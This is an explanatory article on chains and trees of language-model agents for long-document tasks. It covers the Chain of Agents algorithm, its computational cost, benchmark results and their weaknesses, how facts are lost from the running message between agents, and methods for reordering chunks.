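# Chains and trees of language-model agents: how they pass information and where they fail

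## Why work is split among agents, and the two basic shapes

Some tasks are too long or complicated for a single call to a large language model, so designers divide them among several calls, known as agents. The two basic arrangements are chains and trees. In a chain, the agents act one after another, and each passes a written message to the next. In a tree, they act side by side, and further agents combine their reports. Designers use both to answer questions about long documents, summarize books and write software. In the plain form of either, agents have access to each other's work only through messages, so what the messages contain largely determines how good the final answer can be.

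### Tokens, windows and agents

A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate of about 1.33 tokens per English word. At that rate, *The Great Gatsby* is about 64,000 tokens long and *War and Peace* about 753,000.

The context window is the most tokens a model can take in at once. The instructions, the question, the source text and usually the answer all have to fit inside it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, and Anthropic's *Models overview* gives one million for Claude Fable 5.2.

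An agent is one call to a language model, or a series of calls, with its own instructions and its own context. *Cut the Crap* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent by four components: the underlying model, a role, a state built up from earlier exchanges, and tools such as web search. Different agents can share the same model. *Chain of Agents* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the chain for long documents under that name, uses one model for every agent unless it specifies otherwise. "Sixty-four agents" may therefore mean one model called 64 times, each time with different text in its context. When all the agents run on one model, splitting the work changes which text, and how much of it, the model receives in each call, but adds no knowledge that the model lacked.

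A worker is an agent that reads one piece of the input, called a chunk, or does one subtask. A manager is the agent that writes the final answer from the workers' reports. In the 2024 chain design, the manager receives the question and the last worker's message, but not the source text.

The example throughout is an invented novel of 512,000 tokens, or about 384,000 words. A program cuts it into 64 chunks of 8,000 tokens and gives each chunk to a different worker. Each worker needs a window somewhat larger than 8,000 tokens to fit the instructions, the question and the messages as well. In chunk 7, the narrator mentions that Marta is the doctor's daughter. In chunk 50, Marta collects the keys of the mill from a notary under her aunt's will, and nobody in the scene mentions the doctor. A reader asks what the doctor's daughter inherits. This is a multi-hop question because answering it requires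 two or more facts from different places.

Current systems do use pieces of 8,000 tokens, even though a context window can hold a million. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes a small model fine-tuned to work as a group of agents, each limited to 8,000 tokens. On OOLONG-synth, a benchmark that asks for totals over a long document, the group matches GPT-5.4 given the whole document in one window when the document exceeds 40,000 tokens, but does worse on shorter documents.

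### Why split at all

One reason to split work is that the input may not fit in a model's context window. This was usual in 2024, when two of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested could take in only 8,000 tokens. Windows have since grown larger than most books, and the example novel fits easily into GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. It does not fit into the 256,000-token windows of Gemma 4 31B or Kimi K2.6, which anyone can download and run. LongBench v2, one of the benchmarks that Belcak and colleagues used, includes inputs of about two million words, far too long for any of these models. Input size therefore still forces a split for big archives and for smaller models, but no longer for one novel and a frontier model.

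The other reason is that a model may use a long input less reliably than a short one, even when the input fits. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on inputs from 8,000 tokens upward, and five frontier models on inputs of up to 512,000, the length of the example novel. It separated recall, where the answer is stated somewhere in the text, from state tracking, where the model has to work out the answer by following a series of changes. One state-tracking task is a version of the cup game. The input describes 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, followed by a long list of swaps, and the model must say where the balls at one table end up. Recall held nearly steady as inputs grew, while state tracking declined. At 512,000 tokens, the five frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, were close to perfect at recall, but on the cup game and two similar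 tasks they were often no better than a naive guess, and sometimes worse.

Two details limit how far this result applies. Yen and colleagues told the models not to solve the tasks by writing code, though a working agent would often be free to do so. Longer inputs in the cup game also contain more swaps, so the models had more steps to track as well as more text to read. But longer novels also contain more events. The result suggests that a model with the whole novel in its window would easily find the sentence about Marta but have far more trouble working out who holds the mill after a long series of sales, bequests and forfeitures.

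Researchers disagree about why long inputs do harm. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, concluded that length by itself is enough. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, found that when small open models looked up a fact, neutral filler barely reduced their accuracy, while a few statements giving rival answers removed most of it. Liu allows that length may still matter for reasoning. Splitting the input into short chunks removes the problem if length is the cause, but only delays it if rival statements are. Two workers who read conflicting accounts of the will can each report faithfully, and the agent that receives both reports then faces the same conflict.

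### The chain and the tree

In a chain, worker 1 reads chunk 1 together with the question and writes a message. Worker 2 reads that message and chunk 2, then writes a new version, and so on to worker 64, whose version goes to the manager. Zhang and colleagues call the message a communication unit, but "running message" is a plainer name. The novel takes 65 calls, 64 for the workers and one for the manager, and each call after the first must wait for the previous one to finish.

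For the question about the doctor's daughter, worker 7 writes in the running message that her name is Marta. The next 42 workers have no use for this fact but must copy it anyway. When worker 50 reads about the keys, the message already contains the fact that Marta is the doctor's daughter, so the worker can combine the two facts. *Chain of Agents* (Zhang and Sun, 2025), a blog post on the same design, shows this with a family tree split into four chunks. One worker reads that A's child is B, the next finds nothing and forwards the fact, and the last reads that B's child is C and names C as the grandchild.

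In a tree, all 64 workers read at the same time, and none of them sees another's report. An agent then combines several reports into one, which is called a merge. A single manager could do all the merging, but if its window held only 8,000 tokens, the 64 reports would have to average no more than 125 tokens, or fewer than a hundred words each. Designers can loosen this limit by adding levels, so that eight agents each merge eight reports and the manager merges the eight results. This takes 73 calls instead of 65, but they run in only three rounds, so a tree can finish far sooner than a chain.

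The tree is faster, but each worker reads without access to what the others have found. Worker 50 reads that Marta received the keys but can't tell that she is the person in question. Zhang and colleagues write that a tree cannot answer the second step of a question while a different worker holds the answer to the first. This is true of a single worker, but the tree as a whole can still answer if worker 7 reports the kinship and worker 50 reports the keys, because the agent that receives both reports can join them. However, worker 50 may report nothing if it is asked about a doctor's daughter and finds no doctor in its chunk.

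The name "Chain-of-Agents" also refers to a different method. In *Chain-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) train a single model to imitate a team of agents. They record how existing multi-agent systems solve problems, fine-tune the model on those records, and then improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The resulting model switches among roles and tools by itself. The 64 workers in the example follow the 2024 design, which needs no training and passes messages between separate model calls.

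Both shapes depend on shortening text. In information theory, compression is lossy when nobody can rebuild the original from the shortened version. If worker 50 reduces 8,000 tokens to a 200-token message that mentions the mill but leaves out the notary's name, no later agent can recover the name from that message.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. It is measured in bits or nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Suppose that, before reading a message, a reader thinks Marta is equally likely to inherit the mill, the inn, the ferry or the orchard. The reader's uncertainty is two bits. A message that always names the right property carries two bits about the answer, one that always narrows the four options to two carries one bit, and one that only describes the weather carries none, however long it is.

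### The two rivals

One way to avoid handing work from agent to agent is retrieval, usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program cuts the novel into short passages, scores each by its similarity to the question, and gives the best-scoring ones to a single agent. Zhang and colleagues used retrieval with 300-word passages as their baseline. The method takes little computation because the model reads only a small part of the book, but it can miss an essential passage that doesn't resemble the question. A search for "doctor's daughter" and "inherit" will probably find chunk 7 but may well miss a scene in which a woman called Marta signs for some keys. Zhang and Sun describe this kind of failure on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia articles, where the fact needed for the first step often has little in common with the wording of the question. Retrieval also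 helps little with summarizing the whole novel, because there is no particular passage to look for.

The other way is to give one agent the whole input, so nothing gets lost between agents. At Anthropic's list price of $8 per million input tokens, Claude Fable 5.2 can read the entire novel for about $4.10. With a chain on the same model, the customer would pay for the same 512,000 tokens plus the messages between agents, so splitting the work saves the customer nothing on input. It can save the operator a good deal. Belcak and colleagues measured three open models on rented hardware and found that each generated token cost between 3.6 and 7 times as much with a window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000. Retail prices per token usually don't reflect this difference.

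Belcak and colleagues also tested a stronger version of retrieval. They stored the long input as files and let one agent open any part of it with ordinary search commands, so the agent could read about Marta in one place and then look for her elsewhere. Over seven benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 working this way scored between 0.4 points below and 40 points above the same model with the full input in its window, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher in every setting. When the agent's window filled up, the model wrote a summary of its progress, and a fresh call continued from there. This is a handoff through a message, much as in a chain, but it was seldom needed because in most runs the agent found what it needed before the window was full. The method works well for a question about Marta but less well for a request to follow every change of ownership in the novel, because any page the agent skips might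 mention one.

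## How a chain of agents reads a long document

The chain that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024 is a short program that runs an ordinary language model in a loop.

### The algorithm

Let x be the document, q the question and k the number of tokens that fit in the window. The program cuts x into l chunks, each shorter than k, and then runs these steps:

```
CU_0   = empty text
CU_i   = LLM(I_W, CU_{i-1}, c_i, q)      for i = 1, 2, ..., l
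answer = LLM(I_M, CU_l, q)
```

CU is the communication unit, or running message, and c_i is the i-th chunk. I_W is the instruction that every worker gets, and I_M is the manager's instruction. All the reading happens in the second line, where each worker's message replaces the previous one. The program keeps only that message from each call.

The worker's prompt contains the chunk, then the previous message, labeled as a summary of the earlier text, then the question. It also contains an instruction to write a new summary that covers both texts and includes the evidence for an answer, because other agents will rely on it. The manager's prompt includes a note that the source was too long and that a summary takes its place. For a task without a question, such as summarizing a government report, the program leaves that part out and instructs each worker to write a relatively long summary. In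 code completion, the message describes the functions and classes that have appeared so far.

Zhang and colleagues limited each call's output to 1,024 tokens, except for one model that could write 2,048. At the lower limit, the running message cannot exceed about 770 words, whether the document has three chunks or 64.

### A two-hop question through three workers

Zhang and colleagues show the messages from one run on HotpotQA. The question was which celestial body was the primary destination of the space missions that Gary L. Bennett took part in. Worker 1 wrote that Bennett, a scientist and engineer, had contributed to the Voyager, Galileo and Ulysses missions and had won various awards. Worker 2 repeated the three missions and named two of the awards. Worker 3 dropped the awards, kept the missions, and added that Ulysses was a probe launched in 1990 to explore the polar regions of the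 Sun. The manager correctly answered "Sun", while the retrieval baseline answered "Mars".

The answer depends on two facts, that Bennett worked on Ulysses and that Ulysses went to study the Sun. Worker 3 could combine them because the running message already contained the first fact when the second appeared in the text.

If the three workers never saw each other's findings, worker 3 would be like the worker who reads about Marta's keys without knowing who Marta is. It would have a question about Bennett and a passage about a space probe, and if the passage didn't mention Bennett, it would probably report nothing. Neither the workers nor the manager could then answer the question. The chain also depends partly on luck in the order of the passages. If the Ulysses passage had come first, worker 1 would have read it without knowing that Bennett was connected to the mission.

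Parallel workers can avoid this problem if they answer more than one round of questions. *PARSER* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a lead agent that never sees the document but can send questions to a separate reader for each chunk. In the Bennett example, the lead agent could first ask which missions Bennett worked on, then ask where Voyager, Galileo and Ulysses were going. The second question names Ulysses, so the reader with the Ulysses passage could answer it. Every reader goes through its chunk again in each round, for up to 12 rounds, and the program discards replies from readers that find nothing.

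Li, Qiu and colleagues trained the lead agent with reinforcement learning and tested it on HotpotQA questions about texts of 7,000 to 896,000 tokens. With the small model Qwen3.5-4B as lead agent, the system answered 84.6% correctly on average, against 78.9% for the best chain trained on the same model. So workers that can't see each other's findings fail at two-hop questions only if they are limited to one question and one reading.

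### What the chain costs

When a language model reads, it compares each token with itself and all the tokens before it. Reading n tokens in one call therefore takes 1 + 2 + ... + n = n(n+1)/2 comparisons, which is of order n². In the chain, n/k workers each read k tokens and make k(k+1)/2 comparisons, so the total is n(k+1)/2, or order nk.

For the 512,000-token novel, a single agent needs about 131 billion comparisons. Sixty-four workers with 8,000 tokens each need about 2 billion, a 64th as many. If instructions and messages add 1,000 tokens to each call, the total rises to about 2.6 billion, about a fiftieth of the single agent's total. Comparisons are only part of the computation. Much of the rest takes the same amount of work for every token, regardless of its position, so splitting the text doesn't reduce it.

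According to Zhang and colleagues, writing takes computation of order nr with either method, where r is the length of a response in tokens. A single agent writes r tokens and compares each with about n others. Each of the chain's n/k workers also writes r tokens but compares each with only about k others, so the total is the same. But the chain writes far more text. If every worker on the novel used its full 1,024 tokens, the workers would write 65,536 tokens, and the manager would receive only 1,024 of them.

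The novel's 65 calls have to run one after another, so the work on a single question can't be spread across extra hardware. Li, Qiu and colleagues timed MemAgent, a chain trained with reinforcement learning, at 876 seconds per question on 896,000 tokens, and their own parallel system at 78 seconds. At MemAgent's speed, the novel would take a little over eight minutes. The difference was much smaller when the server worked on 16 questions at once (102 seconds for MemAgent and 59 for the parallel system), presumably because other questions could use hardware that a single chain leaves idle.

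### The results of 2024

Zhang and colleagues tested the chain on nine datasets with six models, all now long out of date. Text-bison and text-unicorn, from Google's PaLM 2 family, had context windows of 8,000 tokens. Gemini Ultra had 32,000, and the three Claude 3 models had 200,000. The single-agent baseline gave the same model as much of the document as fitted into its window. The paper also calls this baseline "full context", although Zhang and Sun explain that it truncates any input that is too long.

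The table gives the text-bison scores, all out of 100. Most of the question-answering scores are F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of a reference answer. QuALITY is multiple choice, so its score is the percentage of correct answers. QMSum and GovReport are summarization tasks, and RepoBench-P involves predicting the next line of a program. "Parallel workers" is an alternative design that Zhang and colleagues built for comparison.

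| Dataset | Average words | Average workers | One agent, truncated | Retrieval | Parallel workers | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 10,603 | 2.35 | 45.57 | 51.91 | 50.62 | 53.62 |
| MuSiQue | 12,975 | 2.88 | 26.87 | 33.83 | 29.40 | 37.09 |
| NarrativeQA | 71,787 | 12.45 | 11.96 | 14.20 | 17.04 | 25.26 |
| Qasper | 4,236 | 1.12 | 26.56 | 27.20 | 31.39 | 37.17 |
| QuALITY | 4,936 | 1.31 | 61.86 | 55.28 | 64.20 | 65.42 |
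| QMSum | 12,524 | 2.57 | 15.45 | 15.59 | 15.19 | 16.77 |
| GovReport | 9,239 | 2.03 | 20.60 | 20.83 | 16.54 | 26.11 |
| RepoBench-P | 7,105 | 1.69 | 56.30 | 55.63 | 27.96 | 58.25 |

The chain had the best score on every dataset. Its lead was largest on NarrativeQA, whose questions cover whole books and film scripts. It scored 25.26 there, against 14.20 for retrieval and 11.96 for the truncated input. At 1.33 tokens per word, the truncated agent received only about a twelfth of an average NarrativeQA text, so its low score is unsurprising. With text-unicorn, the chain led retrieval on NarrativeQA by only about one point, 20.37 to 19.12.

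The Claude 3 models could read most of these books in full, but Claude 3 Opus scored only 6.56 on NarrativeQA with its 200,000-token window, compared with 23.96 as a chain with 8,000-token windows. Truncation explains little of this difference, because on texts that fit in the 200,000-token window, Opus scored 7.23 alone and 24.38 as a chain. On the ninth dataset, BookSum, where the task is to summarize whole books, Opus scored 14.00 alone and 17.47 as a chain, and the chain's advantage grew with the length of the book.

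The score of 6.56 is suspiciously low, since text-bison did better after reading a twelfth of the book. One possible reason is that F1 penalizes long answers. If the reference answer has three words and a model includes them in a 40-word reply, its recall is perfect but its precision is 3/40, so it scores about 14, whereas the three words alone would score 100. *Chow-Liu Ordering for Long-Context Reasoning in Chain-of-Agents* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) avoided a similar word-overlap score for this reason. Some of the gap between Opus alone and Opus as a chain may therefore come from the length of the answers rather than how well the model understood the book.

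### Removing and changing parts

In one variant of the chain, tested with text-bison, Zhang and colleagues removed the manager and let the last worker write the answer. The score on MuSiQue, a multi-hop dataset harder than HotpotQA, fell from 37.09 to 26.79, no better than the truncated single agent's score. On HotpotQA, the score fell from 53.62 to 48.58, below that of retrieval. Without a manager, the last worker has to read a chunk, update the evidence and answer the question all at once, which it evidently does badly.

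Zhang and colleagues also tried passing the manager every worker's message, and then only the messages that the workers considered relevant. Both versions lowered the scores, which the researchers attribute to contradictions between the messages. For example, an early worker may suggest an answer that a later one corrects, and a manager that receives both has to choose between them.

They also ran the chain five times on each question, with the chunks in a different random order each time. If the best of the five answers were always picked, the HotpotQA score would rise from 53.62 to 75.73. This is an upper limit, because picking the best answer every time requires knowing the correct one. Much of the gain also comes from having five attempts. Five runs in the normal order, with some randomness in the model's output, reach 67.07 when the best answer is picked, and on NarrativeQA random orders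 do no better than these normal-order runs. When a language model chose among the five random-order runs without being given the correct answer, the HotpotQA score was 59.17, a gain of about 5.5 points for five times the computation.

They also tested the tendency of models to overlook facts in the middle of a long input. As they moved the passage containing the answer, the single agent's score varied by 6.13 points and the chain's by 4.89. Each figure has an uncertainty of about two points, so this is weak evidence that the chain reduces the problem.

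### How much of the gain came from the chain

Seven of the nine datasets averaged fewer than three workers, and some hardly used a chain. Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, averaged 1.12 workers per paper. Every paper needs at least one worker, so at most 12% can have had more than one. For the rest, one worker read the whole paper and wrote a message, and the manager answered from it. The chain still beat the single agent by more than ten points.

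The single agent could read nearly all of these papers in full, so truncation can't explain much of the difference. The extra step of writing out the evidence before answering is the more likely cause. The test without a manager supports this explanation, because removing the manager eliminated about seven of the ten points. Gemini Ultra gained even more on QuALITY, a set of questions about stories that average under 5,000 words. It scored 58.60 with a 32,000-token window, which easily fits a story of that length, and 80.60 as a chain. At least 69% of the stories had only one worker, even in the chain.

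A fairer baseline would have been a single agent that takes notes on the text and then answers from them. Current reasoning models do something similar within a single call, so they would probably get this part of the gain without splitting the text.

In the rival design, the workers ran in parallel. Each one judged whether its chunk contained anything useful and, if so, wrote a message that went straight to the manager. This is a single-level tree, without the repeated merging that larger trees use, so the results don't show how a chain compares with larger trees.

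The comparison is doubtful even as a test of parallel against sequential reading. Most Qasper papers had only one worker, which had no other worker to communicate with, so the two designs should have scored almost the same on Qasper. But the chain led by 5.8 points. Communication could explain that only if the chain led by about 48 points on the few papers that had a second worker. More plausibly, the parallel workers sometimes judged a useful paper to be useless, or their prompts were worse in some other way. On RepoBench-P, the parallel design scored only half as much as the truncated agent.

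NarrativeQA and BookSum are much better tests of the chain itself because they required an average of 12 and 19 workers, respectively. On NarrativeQA, the chain scored 25.26, compared with 17.04 for the parallel workers. This is the best evidence in the 2024 results that passing a message from worker to worker helps.

### How much text each worker should get

With larger chunks, fewer workers rewrite the message, but each worker has more text to search. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku's score on NarrativeQA rose as they widened the window from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, then stayed about level up to 128,000.

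*Tree of Agents* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy peaked at a similar chunk size. They ran the chain with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions about detective novels. Accuracy was 25% with chunks of about 4,000 tokens, 34% with 8,000, 45% with 16,000 and 40% with 32,000. *Traj-CoA* (2025) used a chain to estimate patients' risk of lung cancer from their medical records. With the total length fixed at 80,000 tokens, chunks of 8,000 worked better than chunks of 2,000 or 16,000.

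The best chunk size probably depends on the model. *COSMIR* (Gupta, Gowaiker and colleagues, 2025) ran the chain with 64,000-token chunks on multiple-choice questions about novels. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2026) used 8,000-token chunks on questions from the same benchmark. GPT-4.1 scored 86% with the large chunks and 83% with the small ones. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, scored 65% with the large chunks but only 25% with the small ones, which is no better than guessing among four options. Chunk size may not be the only cause, since the later experiment also limited how long Qwen3-14B could reason. But the results suggest that a strong model can keep a message usable through many more rewrites than a weak one.

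### Re-runs on newer models

The best test of whether the chain is still useful would compare a current model given the whole document in one call with the same model run as an untrained chain on the same document. The re-runs of 2025 and 2026 come close to this test, but each differs from it in some way. Most also used the chain as a baseline for a new method, so the researchers had little reason to tune it.

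Gupta, Gowaiker and colleagues found that the chain still beat a single agent given a truncated input. On the questions about novels, GPT-4.1 scored 86% as a chain and 70% as a single agent, and GPT-4.1-mini scored 72% and 46%. The chain also scored higher on their other two datasets and with Qwen3-14B. But the researchers cut the middle out of longer texts so that the single agent saw at most 128,000 tokens. In one dataset, every text had at least 256,000 tokens, so the single agent missed at least half of each. GPT-4.1 has a context window of about a million tokens and could have read most of these books in full.

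In the main comparison by Yu and colleagues, the chain did worse than separate workers that each read one chunk and then voted on the answer. On the detective novels, DeepSeek-V3 answered 31% of the questions correctly as a chain and 47% with the vote. The chain's main failure was reporting that it couldn't find the answer, which happened in 47% of cases. On multi-hop questions from NovelQA, which covers even longer novels, the chain did better than the vote, with 48% against 41%.

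These results come from only 100 questions per dataset, and the chain used chunks of about 4,000 tokens, the worst of the sizes the researchers tested with Llama. GPT-4o scored 56% on the detective novels in a single call, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about the same, but the chain used neither model.

*HMARS* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares models that are even less evenly matched. A chain built on a 7-billion-parameter model answered 20% of questions correctly, while GPT-5.1 with the full text answered 73%. Most of the questions drew on four or more separate passages. Li, Zheng and colleagues warn that the result doesn't show that chains are weak in general, but they found that when the chain failed, the evidence was often in the document but did not reach the final agent.

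*Traj-CoA* compared the chain, a single call and retrieval, all using MedGemma-27B. It measured how often the model gave a higher risk score to a patient who later developed lung cancer than to one who didn't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The plain chain scored 0.748, a single call with 32,000 tokens 0.743, and retrieval 0.753. With only 28 cancer patients in the test, these scores are effectively tied. The chain read up to 120,000 tokens of each patient's record, but the additional text brought no measurable gain. A single call with 64,000 tokens scored lower, at 0.714.

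Li, Qiu and colleagues gave the whole text to both the chain and the single agent, but the chain, MemAgent, had an advantage because they had trained it on questions from HotpotQA, the dataset they used for the test. The single agent had no such training. With Qwen3.5-4B, the chain scored 81% and the single agent 80% at 7,000 tokens. The scores were 80% and 61% at 224,000 tokens, and 73% and 31% at 896,000. The longest texts exceeded the model's normal window, so the researchers had to extend it, which may have lowered the single agent's scores. *CoEM* (2026) reports a smaller gap between the same two methods, with 76% for the chain and 68% for the single agent when the input contained 1,600 documents.

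A larger model needed the chain much less. In the tests by Li, Qiu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has a million-token context window, read each text in one call and averaged 80%, slightly above the trained chain on Qwen3.5-4B. At 896,000 tokens it still scored 79% at its highest reasoning setting. With reasoning switched off, its score fell to 63%.

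## What the running message keeps and loses

The running message has a fixed length limit, so every worker has to leave something out. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, each worker on the novel can receive about 9,000 tokens of message and new text but pass on only 1,024. The final message has room for about one token for every 500 in the book.

### Deciding what to keep before reading on

The question helps each worker choose what to keep, but it would help much less if the two scenes about Marta came in the opposite order, with the notary in chunk 7 and the kinship in chunk 50. Worker 7 might read about a dozen heirs receiving a dozen properties, with nothing in the chunk or the question to single out Marta. To be safe, the worker would have to copy all twelve bequests, and later workers would have to copy every other detail that might matter, but the message doesn't have room for all of this.

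Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preview-Guided Memory*, prove that better judgment cannot remove this problem entirely. In their simplified task, the first chunk is a list of d random bits, and the second names one position in the list. The reader must report the bit at that position but can carry only b bits from the first chunk to the second. If the reader is wrong with probability e, then

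b ≥ d[1 − h(e)], where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

Here h(e) is the uncertainty, in bits, about a yes-or-no answer that is wrong with probability e. A reader who never errs has h(e) = 0, so it needs room for all d bits. With room for half of them, the error rate is at least 11%. With room for a tenth, it is at least 32%, compared with 50% for guessing. But a reader who learns the position before reading the list needs room for only one bit.

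The proof assumes that every detail is equally likely to matter. Finding out about an inheritance in a novel is an easier case, because most of the novel's sentences are clearly irrelevant to it.

### What a lossless chain would need

Gupta, Singh and colleagues treat the chain as an approximation to a reader who has the whole text at once. They make two assumptions about the message. Given the current message and the next chunk, the earlier chunks would add nothing to the next message. And given the final message and the question, the chunks would add nothing to the answer. If M_i is the message after i chunks, x_i the i-th chunk, q the question and a the chain's answer, then

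```
P(M_{i+1} | x_1, ..., x_{i+1}, M_i) = P(M_{i+1} | M_i, x_{i+1})
P(a | x_1, ..., x_N, q, M_N)        = P(a | M_N, q)
```

Gupta, Singh and colleagues call these equations modeling abstractions, not guarantees about real language models. Taken literally, the equations hold for every chain, even a very bad one, because the program shows each worker only the previous message and one chunk, and shows the manager only the final message. For a chain to be lossless, the answer from the final message must also match the answer that a reader of the whole text would give, and every earlier message must leave that possible however the text continues.

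This is much harder in the middle of the book than at the end. The final message could just be "the mill", but message 7 would have to fit within the same limit everything that any of the next 57 chunks could make important.

### The odds of surviving 64 writings

Even a fact that looks important can be lost through repeated copying. Suppose that each time an agent writes the message, it keeps a given fact with probability 0.98. A fact from chunk 1 is written 64 times, so it reaches the manager with probability 0.98⁶⁴, or about 0.27. A fact from chunk 64 is written only once, so its probability is 0.98. The average over all 64 chunks is 0.56.

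For the question about Marta in the original order, her kinship has to survive 43 writings, by workers 7 to 49. Worker 50 then combines it with the keys, and the combined fact has to survive 15 writings, including worker 50's own. The probability of surviving all 58 is 0.98⁵⁸, or about 0.31. If the two facts traveled to the manager separately, both would have to survive, and the probability would be about 0.23. Combining facts early therefore saves space and makes them more likely to reach the manager.

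Small changes in the survival rate have a large effect. A fact from chunk 1 survives with probability 0.04 if the rate is 0.95 per writing, and with probability 0.94 if it is 0.999. The calculation also simplifies by assuming that the rate is the same for every fact and independent across writings. Workers presumably keep some facts almost every time and drop others immediately, so a fact that has survived 30 writings, whether true or false, will probably survive the next. Most of the loss would then come soon after a fact first appears, and its position in the book would matter less than the calculation suggests.

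### Training a model to maintain the message

The most direct measurements by position come from *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the trained chain mentioned earlier. It used chunks of 5,000 tokens and a message of up to 1,024 tokens. During training, the model reads the document for each question several times, with some randomness, and answers after each reading. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reading's reward and applies the result to every message in that reading. If two readings out of eight succeed, every message in those two gets +0.75 and every message in the other six gets −0.25. Nobody tells the model which facts to keep, and the signal is crude because a poor update gets full credit if the final answer is right.

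The running message works surprisingly well. After training on HotpotQA questions with documents of about 60,000 tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 81% correctly at 7,000 tokens and 72% at 3.5 million, where it had to update the message about 700 times. If the whole decline came from lost facts, and each answer depended on one fact at a random position, each update would keep a given fact with probability of about 0.9996. At that rate, a fact from chunk 1 of the novel would reach the manager with probability 0.97.

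Yu, Chen and colleagues also varied where the key facts appeared. In documents of 448,000 tokens, or about 90 chunks, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 80% when the facts were at the start and a fifth of the way in, and 77% when they were four-fifths of the way in and at the end. With about 128 questions in each test, that difference could be due to chance. If a fact had a constant 98% chance of surviving each step, one from the first chunk would have had only a 16% chance of reaching the end, so that rate describes this chain badly.

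Most of the text in these tests is unrelated Wikipedia articles, which a worker can easily ignore. In a novel, the same people keep returning, so nearly every chunk could seem relevant. The results also depend on the model. In *InfMem*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained MemAgent on Qwen3-4B, and its HotpotQA score fell from 71% at 28,000 tokens to 52% at 896,000, while the untrained chain's score fell from 53% to 40%. Training improved this chain's score at every length but did not stop the decline.

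A chain can score steadily across different positions and still lose accuracy when the facts come in an unhelpful order. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Look Back to Reason Forward*, tested this on 2WikiMultiHopQA, another set of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia. MemAgent's accuracy fell sharply when they put the supporting facts in the reverse of the order a reader would need, with more than half the document between one fact and the next.

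Liang and colleagues traced one such failure. MemAgent had to find the birth date of the author whose novel became the film *Here We Go Round the Mulberry Bush*. It recorded Hunter Davies's birth date at chunk 11 of 23. At chunk 16, it read an entry on the nursery rhyme of the same name and dropped the date. The text identifying Davies as the novelist did not appear until chunk 22.

A longer message might not have helped. When Yu, Chen and colleagues varied the limit from 256 to 4,096 tokens, scores on their benchmarks changed little. Another weakness, which Sheng, Zhang and colleagues describe in *When to Memorize and When to Stop*, is that MemAgent can update its message even when a chunk contains no evidence, which can make the message grow. In a two-hop question, nearly all the updates are of this kind, and each one could lose information.

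### Changing the reading order

If facts get lost because they arrive in an unhelpful order, one remedy is to rearrange the chunks. Zhang and colleagues had already found that different random orders lead to different answers. Gupta, Singh and colleagues choose an order deliberately, before the chain starts:

1. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two chunks is the cosine of the angle between their vectors.
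2. The program compares every pair of chunks. For the novel, that makes 2,016 pairs.
3. It then builds the maximum spanning tree, which is the set of 63 links that connects all 64 chunks with the highest total similarity. One way to do this is to add links from the most similar pair downward, skipping any link that would close a loop.
4. It embeds the question and starts from the chunk most similar to it.
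5. It goes through the tree breadth-first, taking the starting chunk, then all the chunks linked directly to it, then those two links away, and so on.

The tree only determines the reading order. The agents still work in a chain.

The name comes from a 1968 result by Chow and Liu about approximating the joint distribution of many variables. They showed that the closest tree-structured distribution is the one whose links have the highest total mutual information. Gupta, Singh and colleagues use similarity of meaning instead, because they can't estimate mutual information reliably for chunks of text. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that their tree captures the most important dependencies. The notary scene, for example, might be very informative about the doctor's daughter but have little in common with the chunk that introduces her. Even with mutual information, the theorem wouldn't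 determine the order in which to read the chunks.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on multiple-choice questions about novels, with chunks and messages of up to 8,000 tokens. "Similarity order" means reading the chunks in order of their similarity to the question, without a tree.

| Model | Document order | Similarity order | Chow-Liu order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24.89 | 26.20 | 30.26 |
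| GPT-4.1-mini | 65.22 | 67.39 | 70.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.84 | 84.33 | 85.07 |

The Chow-Liu order also scored highest with all three models on two sets of open questions, beating document order by 0.8 to 5.5 points. A language model scored each answer by its relevance to the question, which is weaker evidence than a correct choice among four options. Similarity order did worse than document order in three of the six pairings of model and question set.

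GPT-4.1 gained 2.2 points on the multiple-choice questions and Qwen3-14B gained 5.4. GPT-4.1 had far fewer mistakes left to correct, so its smaller gain doesn't show that order matters less to a strong model. The new order removed 13% of GPT-4.1's errors and only 7% of Qwen3-14B's. The samples are also small. GPT-4.1 went from 111 to 114 correct answers out of 134. Qwen3-14B started at the level of random guessing and rose only a little above it.

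When Gupta, Singh and colleagues switched to another embedding model, GPT-4.1-mini scored 73.26 in document order instead of 65.22, although document order doesn't use embeddings. Perhaps the two tests covered different questions. The Chow-Liu order still came first with the new embedding model, but when the researchers measured similarity by shared words, GPT-4.1-mini scored slightly higher with similarity order (75.00) than with Chow-Liu order (73.90). The gains are consistent enough to suggest that order matters, but their size remains uncertain.

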